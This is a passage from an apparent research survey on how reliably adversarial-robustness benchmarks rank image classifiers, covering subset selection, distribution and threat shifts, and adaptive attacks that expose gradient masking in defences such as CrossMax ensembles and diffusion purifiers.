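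BenchPress predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only scores that predated the model's release and five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random. So predictions don't necessarily get much worse for new models, though half of the errors were larger than these medians. BenchPress also put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, with a five-point margin allowed on the true scores. Most of the differences between leading image defences would fall within that margin.

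The predictions may hold up partly because they start from whole benchmarks instead of single items. A benchmark with hundreds of questions gives a much less noisy score than a sample of 50. If the noise drops from 7 points to 2, the earlier formula's prediction for the model that truly scores 80% rises from 67% to 78%.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* tests whether careful selection still helps in such a split, using older models to choose five benchmarks and then predicting newer models' scores on the others. It recommends a rule called facility location, which takes each benchmark's correlation with the most similar benchmark in the selected set and adds these correlations up. At each step, the rule selects the benchmark that raises this total most. Facility location gave the best predictions on two leaderboards of language models and came close to the best on one for text embeddings,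 which are numerical representations of text. A rule based on mutual information, a measure of how much the selected scores reveal about the rest, did worse on all three.

A date split can make a selection rule look better than it is. On the text-embedding leaderboard, the rule that picks the benchmarks most correlated with all the others scored highest. The score was R², which here measures how much better the predictions are than always guessing the old models' average. If the new models are better overall, a rule can get a high R² by detecting that rise, even if it can't tell the new models apart. This rule lost its lead when R² was computed against the new models' own average. An evaluator who wants a ranking should therefore compute the agreement among the new models alone.

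The paper also held out whole families of related models. Facility location and a closely related method remained the two best on the three main data sets where selection worked at all, but predictions were usually worse for families left out of the selection. How quickly a selection goes out of date is still unknown.

Selection also needs many development models. On a table of 118 models, no method beat a random choice of benchmarks when only a tenth of the models were used for selection. That is about a dozen models, which is more than most of the robustness suites in earlier sections used. On a version of the BenchPress data with 83 models and many missing scores, no method significantly beat random selection either. Low errors like those of Zeng and Papailiopoulos are therefore not evidence that the choice of benchmarks made the predictions accurate.

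### Subsets tailored to each new model

If predictions fail because the development models differ from the new one, an evaluator could choose different development models for each new model. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* does this with TailoredBench. Every new model first answers the same 10 items. The method finds the development models whose results on those items are most similar to the new model's, then uses their full records to choose another 10 to 30 items for the new model alone. It estimates the new model's results on the remaining items from those of the similar models.

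The method addresses the problem that chosen items represent a benchmark less well for new models, which appears even when the models are split at random. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the average distance between an item and the one chosen to represent it was 10.09 units when measured by the development models' results and 12.48 when measured by the new models' results.

Across five benchmarks, TailoredBench reduced the average estimation gap by 31.4% compared with the best of three simpler methods. It also ranked models better. With 20 items, τ rose from 0.86 to 0.90 on HellaSwag and from 0.47 to 0.57 on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

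These tests divided the models at random, so they measured interpolation. A much stronger model might have no close match among the development models, but TailoredBench selects the same number of them for every new model, so it would still use the nearest ones. Ten items are also too few to judge similarity well, because two models that agree on eight of ten could easily agree on anywhere from half to nearly all of a benchmark.

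Tailoring the items to each model also has a disadvantage for ranking. Nie and colleagues tested every defence on the same 512 images, so an easy sample helped them all. When each model gets its own items, one can get an easy set while another gets a hard one. Tailoring still gave a higher τ on randomly split models because better predictions outweighed this disadvantage, but for unfamiliar models the predictions would be worse and the disadvantage would remain.

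### Selection from content instead of model results

Some methods choose items by their content, so the suite has no development models to overfit to. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise it, one such method, Scales++, describes questions by their cognitive demands and needs no earlier model results. It cuts the cost of evaluation by a factor of 18, with an average error of 2.9%.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) applies the same idea to whole data sets. It describes each data set by features such as its size and statistical properties. One of its methods starts with the data set furthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one furthest from those already chosen, to cover as many kinds of data as possible.

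In time-series classification, where models sort sequences of measurements into classes, the best method Gusev and Zaytsev tested needed only 5 of 112 data sets to reach a Spearman's ρ of 0.95 with the full ranking. Several methods also beat random selection on 57 text-embedding tasks. On 30 data sets for recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, the improvement was small and mostly not statistically significant. Gusev and Zaytsev find that success depends partly on how well the features describe the data, because features are useful only if models rank similarly on data sets with similar features.

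That condition may be hard to meet for adversarial robustness. Whether a small perturbation changes a classifier's decision depends on how close the image is to that classifier's decision boundary, which an evaluator can't determine from the image alone. An evaluator could still use content to cover every class of image or every type of harmful request, as *Jailbreak Distillation* did with its balanced suite.

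The content of a model's answers can also help predict its score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts a new model's score from the scores of models that give similar answers to similar questions, even when they haven't answered the same ones. On 18 language tasks scored between 0 and 1, this method had an average error of 0.137 when the new model answered one question per task, against 0.292 for the plain average. With eight questions per task, the plain average was better, at 0.092 against 0.109, and combining several methods lowered the error to 0.073. On a second collection of 16 tasks, the method still beat the plain average at eight questions, with an error of 0.060 against 0.081.

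## Does a ranking on one kind of perturbation hold for others?

Nearly every comparison so far has judged a suite against a reference with the same threat model or the same benchmark items. A deployed classifier may also face photographs taken in fog, or an attacker who warps an image instead of adjusting its pixel values. A suite can rank unseen models perfectly under its own threat model and still rank them wrongly in these cases. Comparing the suite with AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limit can't reveal this.

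Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured how well robustness carries over when only the pictures differ from those used in training (a dataset shift) and when only the attacker's limits differ, allowing changes that the model's training did not prepare it for (a threat shift).

### 706 robust models under new conditions

The collection holds 706 models. Almost all had adversarial training: 396 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 239 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, and 56 on ImageNet under ℓ∞. Of the 23 dataset shifts, 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The other eight are replacement test sets, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which range from new photographs to artistic renditions of the same classes. The six threat shifts are described below.

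Li and colleagues therefore had to attack each model on 79 shifted sets of images as well as the original one, which would have taken too long with AutoAttack. They used MM5, a much smaller suite that is about 32 times faster. On RobustBench's public models, its scores differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average. On ten models tested with both, the two suites give the same ranking within each data set, with and without dataset shift. MM5 overstated the robustness of two defences, MMA and the 2023 model by Xu and colleagues, so Li and colleagues used a stronger version of MM5 on those. Ngnawé and colleagues' estimates from logit margins had failed on the same two defences.

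Robust accuracy fell sharply under both dataset shift and threat shift. The average loss for the CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ was 18 percentage points under each shift. The ℓ2 models lost 20 points under dataset shift and 42 under threat shift, and the ImageNet models lost 27 under dataset shift and 22 under threat shift. The losses varied widely between models, so the ranking changed too. The table gives Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the ranking under each kind of shift, calculated from the scores Li and colleagues list for 59 leading or well-known models.

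| Models | Number | τ under dataset shift | τ under threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 19 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 20 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The first row includes ten models from further down the leaderboard, some of which changed rank a lot, so it may not be typical of all 396 models. But agreement is even lower among the top ten, with a τ of 0.69 under dataset shift and 0.36 under threat shift. The swaps under dataset shift hardly matter because they all involve differences of 0.4 points or less. Under threat shift, the second-ranked model overtakes the first by almost 11 points.

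The largest changes come from single models. A defence called HE rises from 70th place to 3rd when Li and colleagues average results over the two kinds of shift, because it does very well under threat shift. Another called HAT falls from 22nd to 57th. It loses 46 points when the images contain Gaussian noise, while the average model loses 9. Three other versions of HAT on RobustBench don't have this weakness, so testing only those would not have revealed it.

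### Which attacks give similar rankings

Two of the six threat shifts still use the familiar norms, but with a different limit or norm from the one used in training. ReColor changes an image's colours, and StAdv moves its pixels slightly. PPGD and LPA limit a learned measure of how different two images look. The table gives R² values from a 2023 draft of the paper. Each is the square of Pearson's r between robust accuracy under the original threat model and under one of the others. The columns group the defences by the threat model they were trained against.

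| Test attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Average of all six | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, τ equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), so each R² can be converted into the share of model pairs that keep their order. If the correlation is positive, an R² of 0.98 means that about 95% of pairs keep their order, 0.29 means 68%, and 0.02 means 55%, which is little better than guessing. Robustness at 8/255 therefore predicts robustness at 12/255 very well but barely predicts robustness to LPA.

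The last row is misleading on its own. For CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, the average of the six attacks has an R² of 0.84, although three of the attacks individually have R² values below 0.3. An evaluator who saw only the average would conclude that the original ranking carries over well to unfamiliar attacks.

A defence trained on other perturbations can do worse than ordinary adversarial training under an ℓ∞ attack but better under less conventional attacks. The next table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models in per cent. The last column is the average accuracy under the ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA attacks.

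| Defence | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack with dataset shift | Four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.4 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 19.1 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.6 | 16.8 | 48.4 |
| PAT with VR | 72.5 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 55.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The two PAT models were trained against perturbations limited by how different they make an image look, so part of their lead in the last column comes from training on similar attacks. CARD-Deck ranked first on RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions but has almost no robustness to adversarial attacks.

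Rankings agree more closely when the perturbations are more conventional. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks, each adapted to six data sets with two forms of adversarial training. It compares their rankings on unaltered images, common corruptions and attacks under three norms. Spearman's ρ between these rankings averages 0.795 over all the networks, 0.850 over the large ones and 0.611 over the small ones. These averages use absolute values, which count a reversed ranking as agreement, so the signed averages could be lower.

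### What the regression lines predict

Li and colleagues also fitted straight lines that predict a model's robust accuracy under shift from its original robust accuracy x. Their published scores imply roughly these lines for CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞:

- dataset shift: 0.71x − 5.3
- threat shift: 0.47x + 4.8

A model with 60% robust accuracy should therefore have about 37% under dataset shift and 33% under threat shift. A two-point lead shrinks to about 1.4 points under dataset shift and 0.9 under threat shift, so smaller deviations from the trend can reverse the ranking. The slope for fog on ImageNet is only about 0.1, so ten more points of ordinary robustness bring about one more point in fog.

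HE departs far from a line that fits most other models. Its original robust accuracy is 53.8%, from which the lines predict 33.2% under dataset shift and 30.0% under threat shift. It scores 32.5% under dataset shift but 46.2% under threat shift, 16.2 points above the prediction. Li and colleagues call this excess adversarial effective robustness. MMA exceeds its prediction by 10.7 points.

Some of that apparent robustness may reflect weak attacks. Scores under threat shift are also upper bounds on robustness, and for the four less conventional attacks, each score comes from a single procedure. MMA and the model by Xu and colleagues both do unusually well under threat shift, and they are the two defences whose robustness MM5 overestimated. Stronger versions of the unfamiliar attacks might reduce their lead.

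If the line continues to x = 100, its value there is the robustness under shift of a defence that is perfect under the original threat model. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, this limit is 66% under dataset shift and 52% under threat shift. For ImageNet, it is 43% under dataset shift and 52% under threat shift. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods are unlikely to produce high robustness under shift, however much they improve on the usual leaderboard.

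The warning is reasonable, but the limits are rough. The best CIFAR-10 model has an original robust accuracy of about 71%, so the line extends almost 30 points beyond the data. One limit already looks too low. In the 2023 draft, the limit for ℓ2 models under threat shift is 35%, but the leading ℓ2 model in the final paper scores 36.65%.

The mix of models also affects the lines. Li and colleagues trained more than 500 of the 706 models themselves, mostly by repeating a few recipes on 20 architectures, and these models were usually weaker than the published ones. They excluded the weakest models before fitting the lines, and when they raised the cut-off further, R² fell considerably for noise, fog, frost, contrast, glass blur and the artistic renditions. The published models had more varied training, which seems to weaken the relation. Among ℓ2 models, the published models followed a different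 line under threat shift from those Li and colleagues trained. A high R² on many similar models is therefore weak evidence about a new defence trained in another way.

### How an average can hide a reversed ranking

Researchers had already found that, with no attacker involved, models that are more accurate on images like their training images are usually more accurate on other images too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes the relation as linear across many data sets and architectures once the accuracies are converted to log-odds. The pattern also appears in tabular data, for which *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.81.

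A strong relation on average can hide a large group of images on which the ranking is reversed. Suppose five models learn to recognise animals from photographs taken in one park. An evaluator then tests them on 500 daytime and 500 night-time photographs from another. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original park | New park, day | New park, night | New park, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
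| A | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 65 | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| D | 75 | 72 | 44 | 58 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy in the original park has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on all the new photographs, and the models rank in the same order on both. On the night-time photographs, the correlation is −0.99 and the order is reversed. The models that are more accurate in the original park may have learned to rely on colour, which helps by day but fails at night.

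The daytime photographs dominate the overall correlation because the models differ more on them, by 40 points from best to worst, compared with 20 on the night-time photographs. The numerator of Pearson's r, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ), is 500 for the daytime scores and −250 for the night-time scores. For the overall score, it is the average of the two weighted by group size, or 125 when the groups are equal. The overall correlation would stay positive as long as night-time photographs made up less than two thirds of the test.

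### Searching for the images that reverse it

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in real data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set and recorded which test items each model got right. They then used their method, OODSelect, to look for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models that did best under the original conditions do worst.

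Trying every subset is impossible, so OODSelect gives each item j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. A model's score on the subset is its weighted average over the items. The method then adjusts all the weights together, following the gradient, to make this quantity as small as possible:

r(original accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ × (S − Σsⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models, after a transformation that stretches differences near 0 and 100%. The second penalizes total weights far from S. AutoAE adds attacks one at a time, but adding items that way here would have no comparable guarantee, because the objective doesn't have diminishing returns.

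Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using 60% to find the subsets, 20% to choose among versions of the search, and 20% to measure the correlations. For each data set, the next table shows the largest subset they report with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or below. The last two columns compare the full set with the subset.

| Data set | Full set | Subset | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
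|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 → −0.46 | 0.84 → −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 → −0.96 | 0.90 → −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 → −0.54 | 0.81 → −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 → −0.62 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 → −0.40 | 0.60 → −0.54 |
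| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 → −0.33 | 0.61 → −0.43 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 → −0.30 | 0.67 → 0.35 |

Smaller subsets give stronger reversals. On a subset of 30,000 chest X-rays, 42% of the full set, both correlations are −0.99. For sketches, the lowest Pearson correlation is only −0.48, on a subset of ten images.

Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are unchanged under Spearman's ρ. This is true for the X-rays, but in two rows of the table Pearson's r is negative while ρ is still positive. There, the search weakened the ranking without reversing it, and a few models with extreme scores may explain the negative r.

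Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals. On the 30,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong, r is 0.26, compared with 0.85 on random subsets of the same size. People can also make sense of some of the selected groups. The wildlife subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded pictures tend to show animals in the centre of the frame by day. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs is more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set.

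A random split like this one tests only interpolation, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the X-ray test with no architecture family on both sides of the split. The reversal became weaker but remained.

The pattern did not carry over to models that match images with text and had no training on these tasks. Their accuracy on the original images correlated with their accuracy on the selected subsets, with coefficients between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models are robust, because both sets of images may be equally unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data. Either way, a subset that exposes a shared weakness in one population of models may not expose it in another, and the same is true of saved adversarial images.

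### Choosing tests to match an average

In the wildlife example, suppose an evaluator can use only 100 of the 1,000 photographs and picks those that best reproduce the overall ranking. Daytime photographs produce the same ranking and night-time ones produce a conflicting one, so the evaluator keeps only daytime ones. The suite then ranks the models exactly as the full test does (τ = 1), and it may well do the same for unseen models. But it can't show that model E fails on 60% of night-time photographs.

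The same could happen with the six threat shifts. A suite chosen to match their average could keep only ℓ∞ and ReColor and drop LPA and StAdv as noise, even though a robustness ranking is least informative about those two attacks. Before selecting tests, an evaluator should check whether different kinds of test rank the development models differently, and if they do, select from each kind separately and report separate scores. The facility-location rule from the previous section would also help, because it favors suites that contain a test similar to each one in the full collection, including tests whose results differ from the majority.

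The average is still sometimes the right target. If the cameras in the new park take half their pictures at night, model E will identify the most animals overall, and a ranger who wants the highest total should choose it. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) finds that original accuracy is a strong predictor of accuracy elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the view that a relation that holds in aggregate isn't spurious, but they answer that an average can be high while a model fails a particular group, such as patients with one type of disease. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) finds that some whole data sets also depart from the usual positive relation when the models are more varied.

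The case for averaging is weaker when an attacker can choose the conditions. An attacker trying to slip past the cameras will come by night if the park uses model E and by day if it uses model A, and either model will then be right only 40% of the time. Models B and C never fall below 52%, and the model with the best average is tied for last place against this attacker.

### Is AutoAttack at 8/255 a guide to practical robustness?

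Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the standard evaluation is a poor target because its perturbations are unrealistically strong, so a real system could detect them and reject the image. They attacked normally trained networks and passed the attacked images through a simple detector that looks for unusual patterns in an image's frequencies. An attack counted as a success only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against one version of the detector.

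| Attack | CIFAR-10, no detector | CIFAR-10, with detector | Small ImageNet images, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.27 | 0.00 | 11.67 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 0.00 | 11.00 |
| CW | 100 | 42.67 | 48.33 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 53.33 | 53.00 |

CW and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the model, so a detector has little to find. Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack remained easy to detect at lower perturbation limits, and that its success against the detector fell as image resolution rose. They conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not generalise to practical systems, and that a benchmark this strong could discourage methods that would be useful in practice.

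These experiments are good evidence that an undefended network plus a detector stops standard AutoAttack, but weaker evidence about the leaderboard. Small changes are enough to fool an undefended network, but CW and DeepFool would need larger ones against a robust model, and those might be just as easy to detect. The attacks also weren't designed to avoid the detector. The detector's published error rates imply that it flagged 23 unaltered CIFAR-10 images while catching all 300 AutoAttack images. If the test used equal numbers of each, the detector rejected about 8% of the unaltered images.

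Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to measure the robustness of the listed models as accurately as a reasonable amount of computation allows, which is a narrower aim than predicting success in practice. They invite outside evaluations with adaptive attacks so that new defences don't become tailored to AutoAttack. Adding a detector changes the system under test, so a low attack success rate with the detector in place doesn't show that AutoAttack mismeasured the network.

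Lorenz and colleagues compared attacks on undefended networks, so their results don't show whether a more realistic evaluation would rank defences differently. In Li and colleagues' data, rankings at 8/255 and 12/255 are nearly the same, while rankings under ℓ∞ and LPA are almost unrelated. This suggests that the kind of perturbation affects rankings more than the size limit does. Adding more kinds of perturbation may also bring a suite closer to real conditions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier work in which robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural changes in images, and a later study that found a much stronger correlation using a broad range of corruptions.

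## What happens when a defence defeats the attacks in the suite?

A suite can rank models misleadingly even when the images and the attacker's limits stay the same. AutoAE ranked the leading defences almost exactly as AutoAttack did, but nearly all of them relied on adversarial training. Other kinds of defence can make gradient-based attacks fail even though just as many permitted perturbations still fool the model, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out. The suite then overestimates that model's robustness by far more than its rivals', so the model rises in the ranking.

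### How attacks fail on models that aren't robust

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the model's error. Gradient masking occurs when that gradient no longer helps an attack find nearby adversarial examples. *REGroup* (2020) lists three forms: the gradient shrinks to almost nothing, disappears altogether, or contains too much noise.

Overconfident models shrink the gradient that APGD-CE uses, and a different measure of error often solves this problem. A defence can also remove the gradient entirely by processing the image in a way that has no useful derivative. For example, it might round every colour value to one of a few levels. Tiny changes to the image then usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, but a slightly larger change can still cross a rounding threshold and fool the model.

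The usual remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defence's real processing forwards but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The simplest substitute assumes that the processing leaves the image unchanged. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues find that this substitute works fairly well for blurring filters and JPEG compression, whose output stays close to the input. It works much less well for diffusion purifiers, which change even unaltered images considerably. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured this change on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The images' ℓ2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards, so the purifier had not simply undone the attack.

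Noise comes from defences that process the image with fresh randomness each time, which makes the gradient different on every pass. Attackers respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from K passes at each step. Suppose that the average gradient for one colour value is m, and that it varies between passes with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the averaged gradient has the right sign with probability:

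Φ(√K × m/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is a tenth of σ, one pass gives the right sign 54% of the time, 20 passes 67%, and 100 passes 84%. More steps also help, because errors in separate steps partly cancel. A suite with a fixed number of passes and steps may therefore be strong enough for one randomised model and much too weak for another.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

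*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents a defence that combines randomness with an unusual way of reaching a decision. The defence makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4. It adds noise to the copies, shifts them slightly, and varies their contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies at once, scaled back up to the same size.

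The defence then reads a prediction from many of the network's layers, not only the last. An attack that makes the last layer see a car often leaves the middle layers still seeing a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions in three steps:

- from each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score
- from each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives the class
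- use the third-highest remaining score for each class as its final score

The rule stops one badly fooled layer from deciding the outcome, but it also leaves a gradient-based attack with little information about how to improve. Suppose that, after the subtractions, a wrong class has scores of 0, −2, −4, −7 and −9 from five layers, and so a final score of −4. Raising the −7 to −5 would be progress towards fooling the model, but the final score would stay at −4, so the gradient would not reflect that progress.

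Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Their best model without adversarial training combined three networks and scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The best leaderboard scores they listed were 73.71% and 42.67%, and they described their results as third place on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, the scores rose to 78.13% and 51.28%.

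The CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 images, so their standard error is about four points. The CIFAR-100 result depends on how one counts failures. The 48.16% appears to be the model's accuracy when it classified the finished adversarial images again with fresh noise. During the attack, its accuracy had fallen to 37.32%, which would not have beaten the leaderboard. That lower figure may understate the model's robustness, because it can count an image as broken after a single unlucky draw of noise.

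### What an adaptive attack found

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code, attacked 100 images from each data set and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

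| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Also with further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single improvement to the attack came from computing it on a copy of the model that averages the layers' predictions. The same step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 12.4 points, slightly less than the 13.3-point drop from switching from AutoAttack to 500 steps of projected gradient descent. The resulting images fooled the real model. They should have failed if CrossMax had made the model robust, so CrossMax was mostly hiding the gradient. Images computed on one model often work poorly against another, but this copy shares all of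 the real model's layers.

The second team included Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack. They reached 13.8% and 15.9% by adapting APGD, the method behind two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The suite's search algorithm was therefore good enough once it had a useful gradient. Both teams' results are upper bounds, so the true robustness cannot be much higher, and a much lower value is less likely because two separately developed attacks reached similar figures.

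Zhang and colleagues could not attack the three-network models or those with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. There are therefore no adaptive-attack results to compare with the 71.88% and 78.13% scores. The larger model without adversarial training uses the same CrossMax rule, so its score probably overstates its robustness by a similar amount. The adversarially trained model may have gained some real robustness from that training.

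### How far the model moves in the ranking

The CIFAR-100 results allow a comparison with the top two models in RobustBench's ranking.

| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known score |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble everything everywhere, released version | 47.9 | 13.6 |
| MeanSparse | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Wang, 2023, the network that MeanSparse modifies | 42.67 | 42.66 |

The two columns rank the three models in opposite orders (Kendall's τ = −1). The first model was tested on a small set of images, which could explain its lead of about three points under AutoAttack but not its fall of 34 points.

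If the released version were added to the ten CIFAR-10 leaderboard models that Talluri tested, it would rank ninth of 11 by its AutoAttack score and last by its adaptive score, a difference of only two places. The three-network model would have ranked first with its reported 71.88%. If its true robustness is also below that of the weakest of the ten (43.21%), AutoAttack wrongly ranks it above all ten.

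In general, if a suite ranks n models perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, n − 1 pairs are wrong and:

τ = 1 − 4/n

If a suite ranks the worst model first and orders the rest correctly, Kendall's τ is 0.64 with 11 models and 0.96 with 99, roughly the size of RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track. A longer list of ordinary defences therefore raises τ without correcting the error at the top, so an evaluator who wants to pick a winner should check the top entries separately.

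Stronger attacks usually lower the scores of adversarially trained models much less. For three networks that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021, Croce and colleagues report that adding another attack to AutoAttack lowered scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. The drop was about 51 points for the released version of Ensemble everything everywhere.

### Purifiers under better gradients

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier by Nie and colleagues, shows that an adaptive attack can also be too weak. The attack needed gradients through the whole purifier, but storing every denoising step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

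Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This process needs less memory, so the attack can compute gradients through it directly. Under projected gradient descent with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the shorter process.

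Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with six adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, which scored between 59.18% and 65.24% on 512 images. The table shows where DiffPure ranks among the seven under each evaluation.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy | Rank out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64 | 1 |
| AutoAttack, shorter process | 63.60 | 2 |
| Projected gradient descent with EOT, shorter process | 46.84 | 7 |

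DiffPure falls from first to last in the ranking, which gives a τ of 0.43 between the first and last evaluations. The final figure for DiffPure has independent support from *ADBM* (2024), which also found the original evaluation insufficient. Yuezhang and Wei report that *ADBM*'s own estimate was 45.83%.

Lee and Kim re-evaluated three other purifiers whose developers had relied on BPDA.

| Purifier | BPDA | Stronger attack |
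|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

BPDA ranks five of the six pairs of purifiers correctly, although it overstates their robustness by 33 to 52 points. But it would rank three of the purifiers above all six adversarially trained networks, whereas under the stronger attack every purifier scores more than 12 points below the weakest of those networks. Here the masking distorts comparisons between different kinds of defence much more than comparisons between purifiers.

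A defence that defeats the attacks in the suite can look useful even when it makes a model less robust. SODEF, for example, is a defence that developers add to an existing classifier. Lee and Kim report 53.69% robust accuracy for the classifier alone. Adding SODEF appears to raise this to 57.76% under AutoAttack with the adjoint method, but a stronger test with full gradients lowers it to 49.28%, which is below the accuracy of the classifier alone.

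### What counts as robust when the model is random?

Part of DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from randomness. Yuezhang and Wei found that the purifier's noise causes about 170 times as much variance in its output as small changes to the image do. They split measured robustness into the part that remains when the noise is fixed and the part that comes from the attacker not knowing the noise.

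*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the first part by giving the attacker the exact noise the purifier would use. According to Yuezhang and Wei, accuracy then fell to 16.8%. About 30 of the 47 points in Lee and Kim's result therefore seem to depend on the attacker not knowing the noise.

Whether those 30 points should count depends on the threat model. The task is harder for an attacker who can submit an image only once and can't predict the noise, but one who can resubmit the same image needs only one draw of the noise that fails to stop the attack. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the high scores to inaccurate gradients and tests that purify each image only once, and report that the defence collapses once they correct both.

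Averaging gradients over the noise doesn't always solve the problem either. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that gradients from different purifications can conflict, which makes their average a poor guide for the attack. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Evaluators of a randomised defence should therefore report how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the noise.

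*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a DiffPure variant under an attack from DiffBreak that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. This figure doesn't belong in the same ranking, because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of how far each colour value may change.

### RobustBench's safeguards

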